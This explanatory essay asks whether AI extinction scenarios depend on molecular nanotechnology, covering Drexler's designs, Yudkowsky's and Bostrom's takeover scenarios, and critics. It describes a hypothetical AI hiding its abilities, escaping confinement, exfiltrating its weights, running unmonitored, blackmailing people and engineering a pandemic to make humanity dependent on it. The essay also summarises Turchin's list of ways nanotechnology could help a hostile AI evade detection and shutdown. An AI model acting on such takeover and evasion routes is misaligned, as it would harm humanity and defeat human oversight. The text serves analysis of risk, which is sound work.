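# Whether AI-driven catastrophe scenarios depend on molecular nanotechnology

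## Molecular nanotechnology and the kinds of AI catastrophe

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which molecular-scale machines build products by placing reactive molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s, and nobody has yet built the kind of system he described. It comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because some well-known accounts of how an advanced AI could destroy humanity have the AI invent this technology and use it against people. Critics call the technology a fantasy and conclude that the danger is one too. Others answer that pathogens, cyberattacks, robots or persuasion would be enough for a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different technologies, catastrophes or meanings of "depend" in mind.

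### What Drexler proposed

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that the ability to design proteins would let engineers build molecular machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely. He presented the idea to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), updated in 2007 as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. In it, he wrote that all ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. A flint knapper chips off stone a billion trillion atoms at a time, and a chipmaker prints patterns on silicon with light, but neither controls where individual atoms go. Living cells have finer control because their protein machines join specific molecules at specific places.

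Drexler's plan was to start from those protein machines. Engineers would design new ones and use them to build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond. Eventually they would build what he called assemblers, molecular machines that could follow a program to bond atoms, a few at a time, "in virtually any stable pattern". Drexler said that assemblers could also build more assemblers.

All this relies on mechanosynthesis, the making or breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules move about in a liquid and react wherever they happen to collide. If a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, adding another chemical will seldom replace one chosen hydrogen and leave the rest alone. A mechanosynthetic machine would hold the large molecule still and bring a smaller one to the chosen spot. In the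 Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, proponents describe a cycle in which a tool approaches the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws, recharges and returns, probably in an ultra-high vacuum. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of designs for machines that copy themselves, add that the tool could supply energy by pushing, which would force reactions that would not otherwise happen.

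Most of these designs call for diamondoid parts, meaning parts made of stiff, diamond-like networks of strongly bonded atoms, mostly carbon. The Nanofactory Collaboration counts pure diamond, carbon nanotubes and hard ceramics such as silicon carbide as diamondoid, and expects to feed its factories with natural gas, propane or acetylene. Stiffness matters because heat keeps everything at this scale trembling. A part with spring stiffness $k$ at absolute temperature $T$ strays from its intended position by a typical distance of

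$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k}}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which is a small fraction of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times softer would stray ten times as far, and would often set its load down on the wrong atom.

Drexler also calculated in 1986 how fast self-copying machines could multiply, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. His replicator has a billion atoms, enough for several stubby robot arms, a reader for a molecular instruction tape, a simple computer and a wide margin for error. It places a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. One copy therefore takes $10^9 / 10^6 = 1000$ seconds, or about a quarter of an hour. The copies make copies too, so after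 $t$ seconds there are $2^{t/1000}$ replicators. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion, and in less than a day they would weigh a ton. This growth can continue only while chemicals and energy last. The idea of grey goo, a scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world, comes from this calculation.

In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler moved the emphasis from replicators floating in a bottle to a factory that fits on a desk. In Freitas and Merkle's summary of the design, sorting devices pick small organic molecules out of solution and orient them. Mills, which work somewhat like tiny production lines, bond the molecules into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Manipulator arms join these into bigger blocks, and so on through ten stages, with larger and slower machines at each stage. Drexler calls this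 convergent assembly. The factory weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour, so if it can make all of its own parts, it can copy itself in about an hour, although no single machine inside it can copy itself alone.

The two designs are easy to confuse. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by an American charity evaluator, uses "molecular nanotechnology" for the small mobile assemblers of the first book and "atomically precise manufacturing" for the desktop factories of the second. Other writers treat these two terms and "molecular manufacturing" as synonyms. GiveWell reports that Drexler considers his analysis of the mobile assemblers the more uncertain of the two. He also calls "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation, and says that the factories involve no universal assembler that could make any possible object.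 An objection to the mobile assemblers may therefore not apply to the factories.

### Other things that go by the name of nanotechnology

Most of what laboratories and companies call nanotechnology differs from molecular nanotechnology. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, applies the word to the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials show unusual and useful behaviour. That definition covers nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, which manufacturers produce in bulk, and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA with chosen sequences fold themselves into a planned shape in solution. DNA origami is programmable up to a point, but no machine puts the pieces in place, and the product is a tiny object made of DNA. The definition also covers the features of computer chips. These have shrunk enormously since 1986, but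 chipmakers still produce them by Drexler's "bulk" methods, using patterns of light and depositing atoms in large numbers.

GiveWell does not count nanomaterials or DNA origami as atomically precise manufacturing because neither allows the programmable manufacture of large objects. The 2015 US budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but GiveWell found no focused research effort aimed at atomically precise manufacturing. High spending on nanotechnology is therefore very weak evidence of progress towards assemblers.

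### The ribosome

The ribosome is a natural programmable molecular assembler, and every living cell contains thousands of them. It is a particle of RNA and protein, about 20 nanometres across in bacteria, that makes the cell's proteins. It follows instructions on a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a stretch of the cell's DNA, in which each group of three chemical letters stands for one amino acid. Carrier molecules bring the amino acids in. As Freitas and Merkle describe the cycle, a carrier whose own three letters match the exposed group on the strand settles into an entry site. The growing protein chain then moves off the previous carrier and bonds to the new amino acid. The ribosome moves about 1.3 nanometres along the strand, the empty carrier leaves, and the next group of letters is exposed. The same ribosome can make a different protein from a different strand. In bacteria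 at 37 °C, it adds 15 to 40 amino acids per second and gets about one in 2,000 wrong.

Drexler took the ribosome as proof that machines of its size can follow a program to build complex molecules. An assembler would have to do much more. The ribosome works in water and forms one kind of bond, adding twenty kinds of amino acid to the end of a chain that then folds into a soft structure. An assembler would change tools to form several kinds of bond anywhere on a rigid workpiece. The ribosome also does not copy itself. Other enzymes make its RNA, and it is the whole cell that reproduces.

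Assemblers would also need to be more accurate than ribosomes. The smallest assembler in *Nanosystems*, as Freitas and Merkle report it, has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms and can tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each operation places one atom, a copy of that machine contains 0.2 mistakes on average, so most copies are perfect. At the ribosome's error rate, each copy would contain 10,000 mistakes. Cells can be much more accurate than the ribosome when necessary. Drexler points to DNA-copying machinery that makes less than one error in 100 billion operations because enzymes proofread the copy. Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley debated whether assemblers are physically possible in a well-known exchange, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

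### Kinds of AI catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers several kinds of event that do not all require the same technology, partly because they involve different actors. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI to cause harm. They can already act in the physical world, and they have money and a place in society. The AI gives them uplift, which is the increase in what a person can achieve with AI help compared with working without it. A group that wants to release a pathogen lacks knowledge and laboratory skill, but it does not need molecular nanotechnology.

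In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, in ways they cannot stop. It can initially act in the physical world only through machines it can command or people it can persuade, pay or deceive. Molecular nanotechnology appears in such scenarios because it would shorten this period of dependence, giving the AI its own factories after a few orders to laboratories. These scenarios usually assume a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, since a lesser system would have little prospect of secretly inventing what human chemists, working openly, have not managed.

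The scenarios also differ in severity. A mass-casualty catastrophe kills a million people or more but leaves humanity in existence and in charge. It requires no exotic technology; the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over humanity, whether or not people die. Keeping that power is the hard part, because people will try to win it back. Extinction means the death of every human being, which is hard to achieve because even a weapon that killed 99 percent of eight billion people would leave 80 million survivors, many of them in remote places and all of them warned.

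An AI might take over without causing human extinction, ruling indefinitely over living people and letting them run the power stations. It might also kill everyone and then stop working when the electricity fails. To outlast humanity, it would need self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. An AI with any plans for the period after human extinction has a strong reason to secure this first. That is why molecular nanotechnology is so important in the extinction scenarios. Factories that copy themselves from simple feedstocks could produce the weapons and also replace the mines, chip plants and power grids that people now operate, whereas a pathogen could only kill people.

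### What "depend" can mean

Two people who agree on the technology and the outcome can still mean different things when they say that the catastrophe depends on nanotechnology.

They may mean that molecular nanotechnology is a premise of the argument. One such argument is that a superintelligence could kill everyone within days because it could build self-copying nanomachines. If such machines are impossible, this argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

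Or they may mean that nanotechnology is one route among several. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has three independent routes to some catastrophe, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27 percent. Without the nanotechnology route it is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 percent, so most of the risk remains. Real routes are probably not independent, since an AI capable enough for one is likely to be capable enough for another. The more often the routes succeed or fail together, the less removing one reduces the risk. But this assumes that the remaining routes lead to the same catastrophe, and routes that could kill a million people may not be able to kill everyone.

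A weaker claim is that nanotechnology makes a catastrophe faster or more likely without being necessary for it. Suppose an AI could build a self-sufficient robot industry in ten years with ordinary machines, or in a few weeks with self-copying factories. If people have a 20 percent chance each year of noticing the plan and stopping it, the chance that they fail to stop it within ten years is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. So nanotechnology can account for most of the danger even if it only saves time.

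Scenarios make it harder to tell which of these claims an author is making. Anyone who says that an AI could kill everybody will be asked how, and has to pick some method to answer. Refuting that method refutes the scenario, but perhaps not the broader claim that an AI could kill everybody. An author who then replies that the AI would find another way should explain what the other ways are, or at least why there should be any.

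Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known source of scenarios in which a superintelligence builds diamondoid machines. He and his colleague Nate Soares offer these as examples of what such an AI could do, which makes nanotechnology one route among several, though an especially fast one. Critics such as the pseudonymous physicist titotal reply that the technology is much too far from reality to make such a scenario plausible, and some treat it as a premise without which the case for extinction fails. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, holds that AI systems in large enough numbers could defeat humanity with existing kinds of technology and without being superintelligent. For those who worry mainly about misuse, especially engineered pandemics, it matters very little whether anyone can build a molecular assembler.

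## The case that a superintelligent AI would use molecular nanotechnology

Since at least 2008, Yudkowsky has described versions of a scenario in which a superintelligence starts with little more than an internet connection. It orders custom-made molecules from commercial suppliers and uses them to build its own industry before anyone notices.

### Yudkowsky's scenario, from 2008 to 2022

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human one, completing a year of thought every 31 seconds. If it had to wait three days for a parcel, it would have more than 8,000 years to think. Such a mind has a strong reason to acquire tools that move about as fast as it thinks, and molecular machines can move far faster than human hands.

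To get molecular nanotechnology, the AI first works out how to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes and do chosen jobs. It sends the matching DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order. It then finds someone it can pay, blackmail or deceive into mixing what arrives. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude machine that works in water and, like a ribosome, follows instructions from outside. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has the technology. Yudkowsky guessed that, once the AI had learned to design proteins, the remaining steps might take about a week.

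Eliezer Yudkowsky gave little space to weapons in 2008. He wrote that an AI with molecular factories would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange the matter of the solar system, including human bodies, to suit its own goals. "AGI Ruin" (2022), his essay listing reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, describes the same early steps but ends with an attack. The first factory leads to what he calls diamondoid bacteria, microscopic machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and wait before killing everyone at the same moment.

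Some critics object that protein ordered by mail would arrive in amounts far too small to overpower the world's armies. The starting amount hardly matters if the machines can copy themselves. Drexler calculated that a single microscopic replicator would become a ton of replicators in less than a day. The objection is much stronger if the first factory cannot copy itself, because the AI would have to keep placing orders, and each order could make someone suspicious.

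### Why Yudkowsky calls it a lower bound

Yudkowsky introduces the 2022 scenario as his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He means that an AI much smarter than he is would find a plan at least as good as his, not that events will follow this path. He made a similar remark in 2008, when he said that he might think of a better way himself if he had 19,000 years to think, which is what a millionfold speed-up would fit into a week.

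The logic is simple. Suppose the AI can choose among several plans, that plan $i$ would succeed with probability $P_i$, and that $P_n$ is the figure for the nanotechnology plan. An AI that picks its best plan succeeds with probability

$$\max_i P_i \ge P_n$$

People can accept this inequality and still disagree about $P_n$. Yudkowsky thinks it is high, partly because he thinks Drexler's *Nanosystems* showed, with deliberately cautious calculations, that the machines are physically possible. He also thinks that finding a way to build them is mostly a matter of thinking. If he is wrong about either, $P_n$ may be close to zero, and we then learn almost nothing from the inequality, since the AI's other plans might be excellent or hopeless.

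Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that a superintelligence might not use nanotechnology for its first move, but their best guess is that it could work out how to build it. They don't predict which technology it would use, but they think it would most likely find "some technology at least as powerful as nanotech", after which humanity loses. They add that the guess "isn't critical" to the book, because they believe a superintelligence would beat humanity even if no such decisive technology existed.

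### Bostrom's phases of a takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the scenario to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), which retold Yudkowsky's version as part of a general account of how an AI might take over. He divided the process into four phases. In the first, human programmers do most of the work of improving the AI. In the second, the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself, quickly becoming superintelligent. In the third, it hides its abilities and aims while it gathers resources and, if its developers have confined it, talks or hacks its way out. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly.

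In Bostrom's scenario, molecular nanotechnology first appears in the third phase and causes harm in the fourth, when the AI acts openly. Bostrom suggested that the AI might begin the fourth phase with a strike that wipes out humanity. If it used a self-copying weapon, it would need only a microscopic initial stock, which it could let spread around the world at concentrations too low to detect. He also described an AI so secure that it does not bother to attack. It covers the planet with solar panels, reactors and computers, and people die because nothing is left for them to live on.

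Bostrom pointed out that only two steps in Yudkowsky's plan require superhuman ability: designing the proteins, and getting from the first crude machine to advanced nanotechnology. People fall for online deceptions every day, and a human thought of the whole plan. But the plan's critics find the two superhuman steps the least believable, so the ease of the others does little to make the plan more probable.

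Bostrom thought an AI might take power without nanotechnology, by manipulating politics, financial markets or the flow of information, or by hacking existing weapons. He saw speed as the main advantage of nanotechnology, because these methods might be needlessly slow for an AI that could build its own infrastructure with molecular machines.

### The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

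Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in the second part of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI called Sable succeeds mostly with much more familiar technology. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains Sable and rents it to other companies. Copies running on customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and obtain 2,000 graphics processors through some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail, so that one copy can run unmonitored.

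For months Sable gathers money and influence. It befriends lonely people, runs scams, takes remote jobs using AI-generated video, and gives criminals better tools. It encourages robotics research and looks for ways into biological laboratories. It also sabotages rival AI projects, but cannot reach some military ones. To weaken human control without losing the people who run the power stations and chip plants, it designs a contagious virus that gives its victims several kinds of cancer about a month after a mild illness. Each patient needs a separate cure that takes an AI an hour to work out, so humanity devotes every available processor to running Sable. A tenth of the world's people die within six months, and humanoid robots gradually take over the work of the dead.

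Molecular machines appear only in the last chapter, three years after Sable left the laboratory. By then a shrinking human population runs the world's infrastructure alongside robots that Sable controls. Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely, and it becomes superintelligent. Within about a week it builds "neo-ribosomes", molecular factories that work with more strongly bonded materials than natural ribosomes do. Self-copying machines follow, and then so many fusion reactors that their heat boils the oceans. Sable probably kills the remaining people on purpose, though they might instead die because the planet is no longer habitable.

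In this story, Sable gains power without molecular nanotechnology, which appears once Sable no longer needs people. Gaining power this way is still demanding, because Sable needs a virus that would be a great feat of biological design, robots good enough to replace dying workers, and people's continued trust during the crisis it has caused.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose this plot because they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story, not because they had come to think nanotechnology unlikely. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain this choice and call it "entirely plausible" that Sable could have become superintelligent immediately and skipped to the final chapter. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe that chapter as their best guess at what is physically possible, but concede that each named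 technology is speculative. They write in *Resources for Part II* that the whole scenario "isn't a prediction", since a chain of individually plausible events quickly becomes improbable as it gets longer. They rest their case on the book's earlier arguments, and in *Why did you pick this setup?* they describe the plot as one of many routes to the same end.

In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, computers and raw materials. An AI that did not care about people would therefore keep building until there was no room for them, and they would die as ants die under a skyscraper. This argument does not depend on a weapon or any particular method of construction, but it does assume that the AI could build on that scale without people stopping it.

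### What nanotechnology would do for an AI

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, asked why nanotechnology keeps appearing in AI catastrophe scenarios. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he lists five things nanotechnology would give a hostile AI.

One reason an AI might use molecular nanotechnology is concealment. Mines, robot factories and power stations are large, and Turchin expects people to attack them before the AI could finish building. A factory in a beaker would be very hard to notice. Another reason is the speed of the attack. If everyone dies at once, nobody can strike back at data centres or shut down the electricity grid.

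For extinction, the most important advantage is independence from people, which molecular factories powered by sunlight could provide. Construction could also be fast enough to give the first AI to try it a decisive lead. Turchin allows a few weeks for obtaining the first DNA and a few days for the first machines to multiply. Nanotechnology could also provide better computers. An AI that moved onto them would no longer be confined to a few data centres that people can bomb or switch off, and rival AIs would find it harder to catch up.

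These advantages can partly substitute for one another. In the 2025 book, Sable does not need to kill everyone in one second because hardly anyone realises there is an enemy to fight. It does not need a hidden industry either, because people build the robots and run the processors for it. Conversely, an AI that could win in an afternoon would have less need for deception. Independence from human labour is harder to replace, at least if the AI is to survive its victory. Turchin concludes that every scenario in which an AI kills all humans and then rules the planet needs infrastructure that runs without them. He considers nanotechnology the best candidate for providing it, but not the only one.

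Turchin mentions two technologies that might offer most of the same advantages: robots so common that every household owns one, and living organisms that an AI could program to do its work. He regards these organisms as a form of nanotechnology and doubts that an AI could run its own computations on them. He also notes that defenders could use the list to decide where to look. They could, for example, tighten control of DNA synthesis or develop ways to detect molecular machines.

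### The argument from biology

All this assumes that such machines are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that living things already prove they are, and that engineers could do much better.

Cells are full of molecular machinery. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. In ATP synthase, which makes the cell's main energy-carrying molecule, a flow of protons turns a rotor. Algae are self-copying, solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two.

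Ribosomes produce only proteins, but some proteins help the body to lay down bone, and others make the components of lignin, the tough polymer that stiffens wood. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that a designer could use ribosomes to make protein tools, and use these to make smaller and more precise tools out of stronger materials. They think it "almost certainly possible" for DNA to code for a tiny arm that positions individual atoms. Evolution would be unlikely to produce such an arm even if it were fairly easy to build, because a partly formed arm is of no use to the organism.

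Algae are good evidence that a self-copying, solar-powered factory is possible. They are weaker evidence for the machines in "AGI Ruin", which would copy themselves from air and sunlight alone, something no known organism does. Algae grow in water or damp places and need phosphorus, iron and other minerals.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology is far from the physical limit because evolution searches slowly and narrowly. They calculate that a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent, a large advantage, has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes 768 generations on average when it does. Features that need several changes at once are even harder for evolution to produce. If five genes are useful only in combination, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 has all five.

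Evolution also cannot scrap a design and start again, as an engineer can. A nerve between the giraffe's brain and throat runs down the whole neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up, because the same route was short in fish. Human engineers have already built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

To illustrate what lies beyond biology, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, essentially a tiny pressure tank made of diamond or a similar crystal. Freitas calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Nobody knows how to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that Freitas's design may not work, but think it very unlikely that every possible design would fail.

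Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a precedent for reasoning from biology to future technology. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman observed that DNA stores a bit of information in about fifty atoms. Allowing a hundred atoms per bit, he calculated that every book ever written would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. Computer storage has since shrunk enormously, as he expected. But a modern two-terabyte memory card holds one fifty-seventh as much as Feynman's cube, in a storage element measuring 0.6 millimetres per side. If that element is also a cube, Feynman's density is still about 6,000 times higher, more than sixty years after the lecture. An argument from physical limits can be right about the direction of technology and still give very little idea of how long it will take to approach those limits. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would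 get there much faster than people.

Freitas calculated that in an all-out attack on the living world, machines running on sunlight and air could multiply until they blacked out the sky in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares quote this result, but warn in a note that some of its cautious assumptions lengthen the estimate and others shorten it, so the true minimum could be three hours or thirty days.

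### The dispute over covalent bonds

Yudkowsky's explanation of why flesh is so much weaker than diamond led to a long argument about chemistry. A covalent bond forms when two atoms share electrons. In diamond, every carbon atom has four of these bonds in a rigid lattice. Breaking one takes about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, roughly 120 times the typical energy of heat motion at room temperature, $k_B T$. Yudkowsky and Soares say the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker, and possibly hundreds of times weaker. A contact a hundred times weaker than a covalent bond has about the same energy as heat motion, so a protein needs many such contacts to keep its shape.

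Yudkowsky calls these forces "static cling". He thinks evolution favored loosely folded proteins because a small change to one often gives a slightly different protein that still works, and occasionally works better. Random changes to a tightly bonded structure would seldom do anything useful. An engineer who did not depend on random changes could use the stronger bonds throughout. He therefore expects designed machines to cut through living cells easily, and has mostly replaced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" with "covalently bonded" bacteria.

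The physicist titotal objected that the new phrase is worse than the old one. Covalent bonds are the most common kind in organic chemistry, and ordinary bacteria are full of them. The backbone of every protein is a chain of covalently bonded atoms. Titotal compared saying that static cling holds proteins together to saying that string holds together a structure built around steel wire, because string fastens some of the folds. Heat can break all the weak contacts in a protein, but the backbone stays intact, so the protein will often fold back into shape when it cools.

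Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to explain to a general audience how a superintelligence could kill people, and that the extra chemistry would not change the explanation. Cell membranes do rely on weak forces, and a machine with a solid covalent shell could tear them. He and Soares are more exact in the supplement, where they state that protein backbones are covalent and that sulphur bonds make nails harder than skin. They object that strong bonds are too sparse in living tissue. Wood, for example, is much weaker than diamond even though its lignin has strong bonds, because the links between its molecules are fewer and less regular.

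Little about the chemistry is still in dispute. titotal accepts that a densely bonded structure would be stronger than a protein, and offered Yudkowsky an accurate two-sentence version of his point. The criticism of Yudkowsky's wording is fair, since a reader who hears only about static cling will overestimate the advantage of a designed machine. But it does not refute the claim that stronger materials exist and that evolution makes little use of them.

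The remaining disagreement is about whether stronger materials make better molecular machines. titotal thinks that enzymes can do impressive things because they are flexible, and that diamond's stiffness makes it less versatile. The forum post *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* adds that "strength" covers several properties, so a material can resist pulling or squeezing and still shatter when hit. A large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some protein-based materials, and badly fused diamond grains could crumble like sand. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that diamond is brittle, but maintain that evolution has come nowhere near the best compromise.

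Drexler chose diamondoid parts mainly for their stiffness, not their toughness or hardness. An enzyme has no stiff arm and instead fits closely around the molecule it works on, which is effective but limits each enzyme to a narrow range of jobs. Biology demonstrates only the flexible approach, and laboratory evidence that the stiff one works is thin so far.

Another forum post, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, tries to make the case without relying on Drexler's designs. It argues that the number of possible molecular machines is so large that a critic would have to show that existing biology is close to the best possible in every important respect, which nobody has done. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nothing better than biology can exist, but it isn't evidence that an AI could find something better within weeks. In case nothing can beat biology at the molecular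 scale, the post also offers alternatives, including engineered organisms that build power stations, and ordinary robotic factories that copy themselves about every five weeks. Growing a millionfold takes 20 doublings, which is 20 hours for machines that double hourly and nearly two years for the robotic factories. As one commenter noted, people could also see the factories and the robots guarding them.

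## The case that the argument for AI catastrophe rests on nanotechnology

Critics of the argument for AI catastrophe can start from simple arithmetic. In Yudkowsky's scenario, somebody builds a superintelligence that would be willing to kill people, and the superintelligence then gets molecular nanotechnology to work. Call these events $A$ and $N$. The probability that both happen is

$$P(A \text{ and } N) = P(A) \times P(N \mid A)$$

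where $P(N \mid A)$ is the probability of $N$ if $A$ happens. If each factor were 10 percent, an invented figure, the product would be 1 percent. Every further requirement, such as nobody becoming suspicious of the AI's orders, makes it smaller still.

This is correct, but it is easy to use the wrong number for $P(N \mid A)$, which is the chance that a superintelligence would build an assembler, not the chance that human chemists will build one this century. A critic might put the chemists' chance at 1 percent and still think a superintelligence's chance is much higher, since by definition it is much better at research. Using the 1 percent figure for $P(N \mid A)$ assumes that the AI's intelligence makes no difference, which is the point in dispute.

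The product is also the probability of only one scenario. To conclude that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a critic must add that an AI without nanotechnology would have no other good way to cause one. Critics understandably concentrate on the nanotechnology scenario instead. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no standard argument or unifying text for them to answer.

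### The 2013 dispute on LessWrong

Some of the people who worried early on that nanotechnology weakens the case for AI danger believed in the danger themselves. In June 2013 a doctoral student in computational materials science, writing as leplen, posted *For FAI* on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. FAI stands for "friendly AI", the forum's term at the time for a powerful AI that would be good for humanity. leplen asked whether people who wanted others to take the subject seriously should keep bringing up molecular nanotechnology.

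leplen called nanotechnology a burdensome detail, meaning a detail that makes a story feel more believable while making it less probable. "An AI takes over the world" has to be at least as likely as "an AI takes over the world with nanotechnology", although the longer version gives the listener something to picture. leplen also thought that this particular detail would fail to persuade. A physicist who hears that a clever enough computer could order some bottles of chemicals and build nanobots will suspect a crackpot, and may stop listening before the better arguments arrive. leplen admitted that this would have been their own reaction if they had not already come to trust the forum's other writing.

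leplen did not go on to dismiss the danger. They were "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. To leplen, nanotechnology was an unlikely and unnecessary addition to an argument that was already good.

Yudkowsky replied that he thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* had settled the physics. leplen answered that the audience did not consider it settled, and that a speaker should not rely on a controversial claim unnecessarily. Yudkowsky objected that someone who says a claim has no support, and then learns of a technical book that supports it, should withdraw the complaint before moving on to publicity. leplen did not accept that the book was strong support, but had read only the opening chapters of the dissertation behind it and claimed no firm opinion on whether the technology would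 work.

Several commenters defended nanotechnology as an example. One said that people often assume an AI could never kill everyone because it is only a computer and will always need human help, and that nanotechnology gives them an easy way to see how this could be wrong. Another replied that God or the Devil would serve equally well. This is a little unfair, since Drexler had published calculations about nanotechnology, but an example can only correct a mistaken intuition if the listener finds the example possible.

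Others used the lower-bound argument, so their real claim is that nanotechnology *or something equally powerful* is possible. That is more probable than the claim about nanotechnology alone, but much harder to check, because a chemist can look for mistakes in a design for an assembler but not in an unspecified technology.

One long comment distinguished whether nanotechnology is good publicity from whether it is a real danger, two questions the thread had conflated. If the same precautions would work with or without nanotechnology, campaigners lose nothing by leaving it out. But if an AI could build it, and stopping that would take special precautions, a campaign that never mentions it may win support for the wrong precautions.

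leplen had little evidence about how outsiders would react, beyond their own feelings and a sense of what their colleagues would say. Ten years later, a prominent critic reacted much as leplen had feared.

### Torres and "diamondoid bacteria"

The philosopher Émile Torres once found the arguments that AI could cause human extinction somewhat convincing, but had changed their mind by the summer of 2023, as they explained in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area.) Torres's main objection was that nobody could say how an AI would kill everyone on Earth, including people in the Amazon rainforest and Antarctica.

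Torres quoted three scenarios for AI catastrophe. Bostrom imagined hidden nanofactories suddenly producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots from every square metre of the globe. Yudkowsky suggested a mild, very contagious virus that alters people's brains so that a certain musical tone makes them suggestible. He also proposed diamondoid bacteria. Torres asked whether any of this made sense or was "utter madness", and demanded extraordinary evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

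Torres then considered two replies. The first is that a superintelligence would invent things we cannot understand, just as a Neanderthal could not understand a smartphone. Torres answered that once we allow technology that looks like magic, we can no longer predict anything, including whether the AI would destroy us. The second is that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. Torres compared this to a warning that your next sneeze will blow up the universe, which you would be foolish to heed even though you can't be certain it is false.

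The sneeze comparison works against people who accept that the probability is tiny, but not against Yudkowsky, who thinks it is high. The objection about magic is more serious, because it applies to the "something equally powerful" defence from 2013. Still, people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the method. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. That confidence comes from thousands of earlier games, though, and no superintelligence has ever competed with humanity. Defenders therefore need some other reason to think that intelligence would be decisive outside a game, where an AI needs materials, time and people's cooperation.

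Torres's article does not examine the chemistry, and its three scenarios are among the strangest available. Showing that they sound mad does not settle whether an AI could do comparable harm with ordinary weapons or an ordinary pathogen.

Two years later, Torres reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2025). Torres again mocked Yudkowsky over nanotechnology, this time for predicting that it would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010. That failed forecast is a good reason to distrust his sense of how quickly nanotechnology will arrive. But Torres agreed with him that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default". Torres argued, much as Soares had, that a system able to outmanoeuvre people in every important way would probably destroy them as a side effect of whatever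 it was doing. Torres did not think such a system was close, and wanted a permanent ban on building one.

The later view does not rely on nanotechnology. It also lacks the detailed account of a method that Torres asked for in 2023.

### What happens to the total when one route is removed

The critics' inference can be tested with numbers. All of those that follow are invented. Suppose that a hostile superintelligence exists, that it would succeed through nanotechnology with probability $N = 0.3$, and that it would succeed through all other routes taken together with probability $R = 0.2$. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

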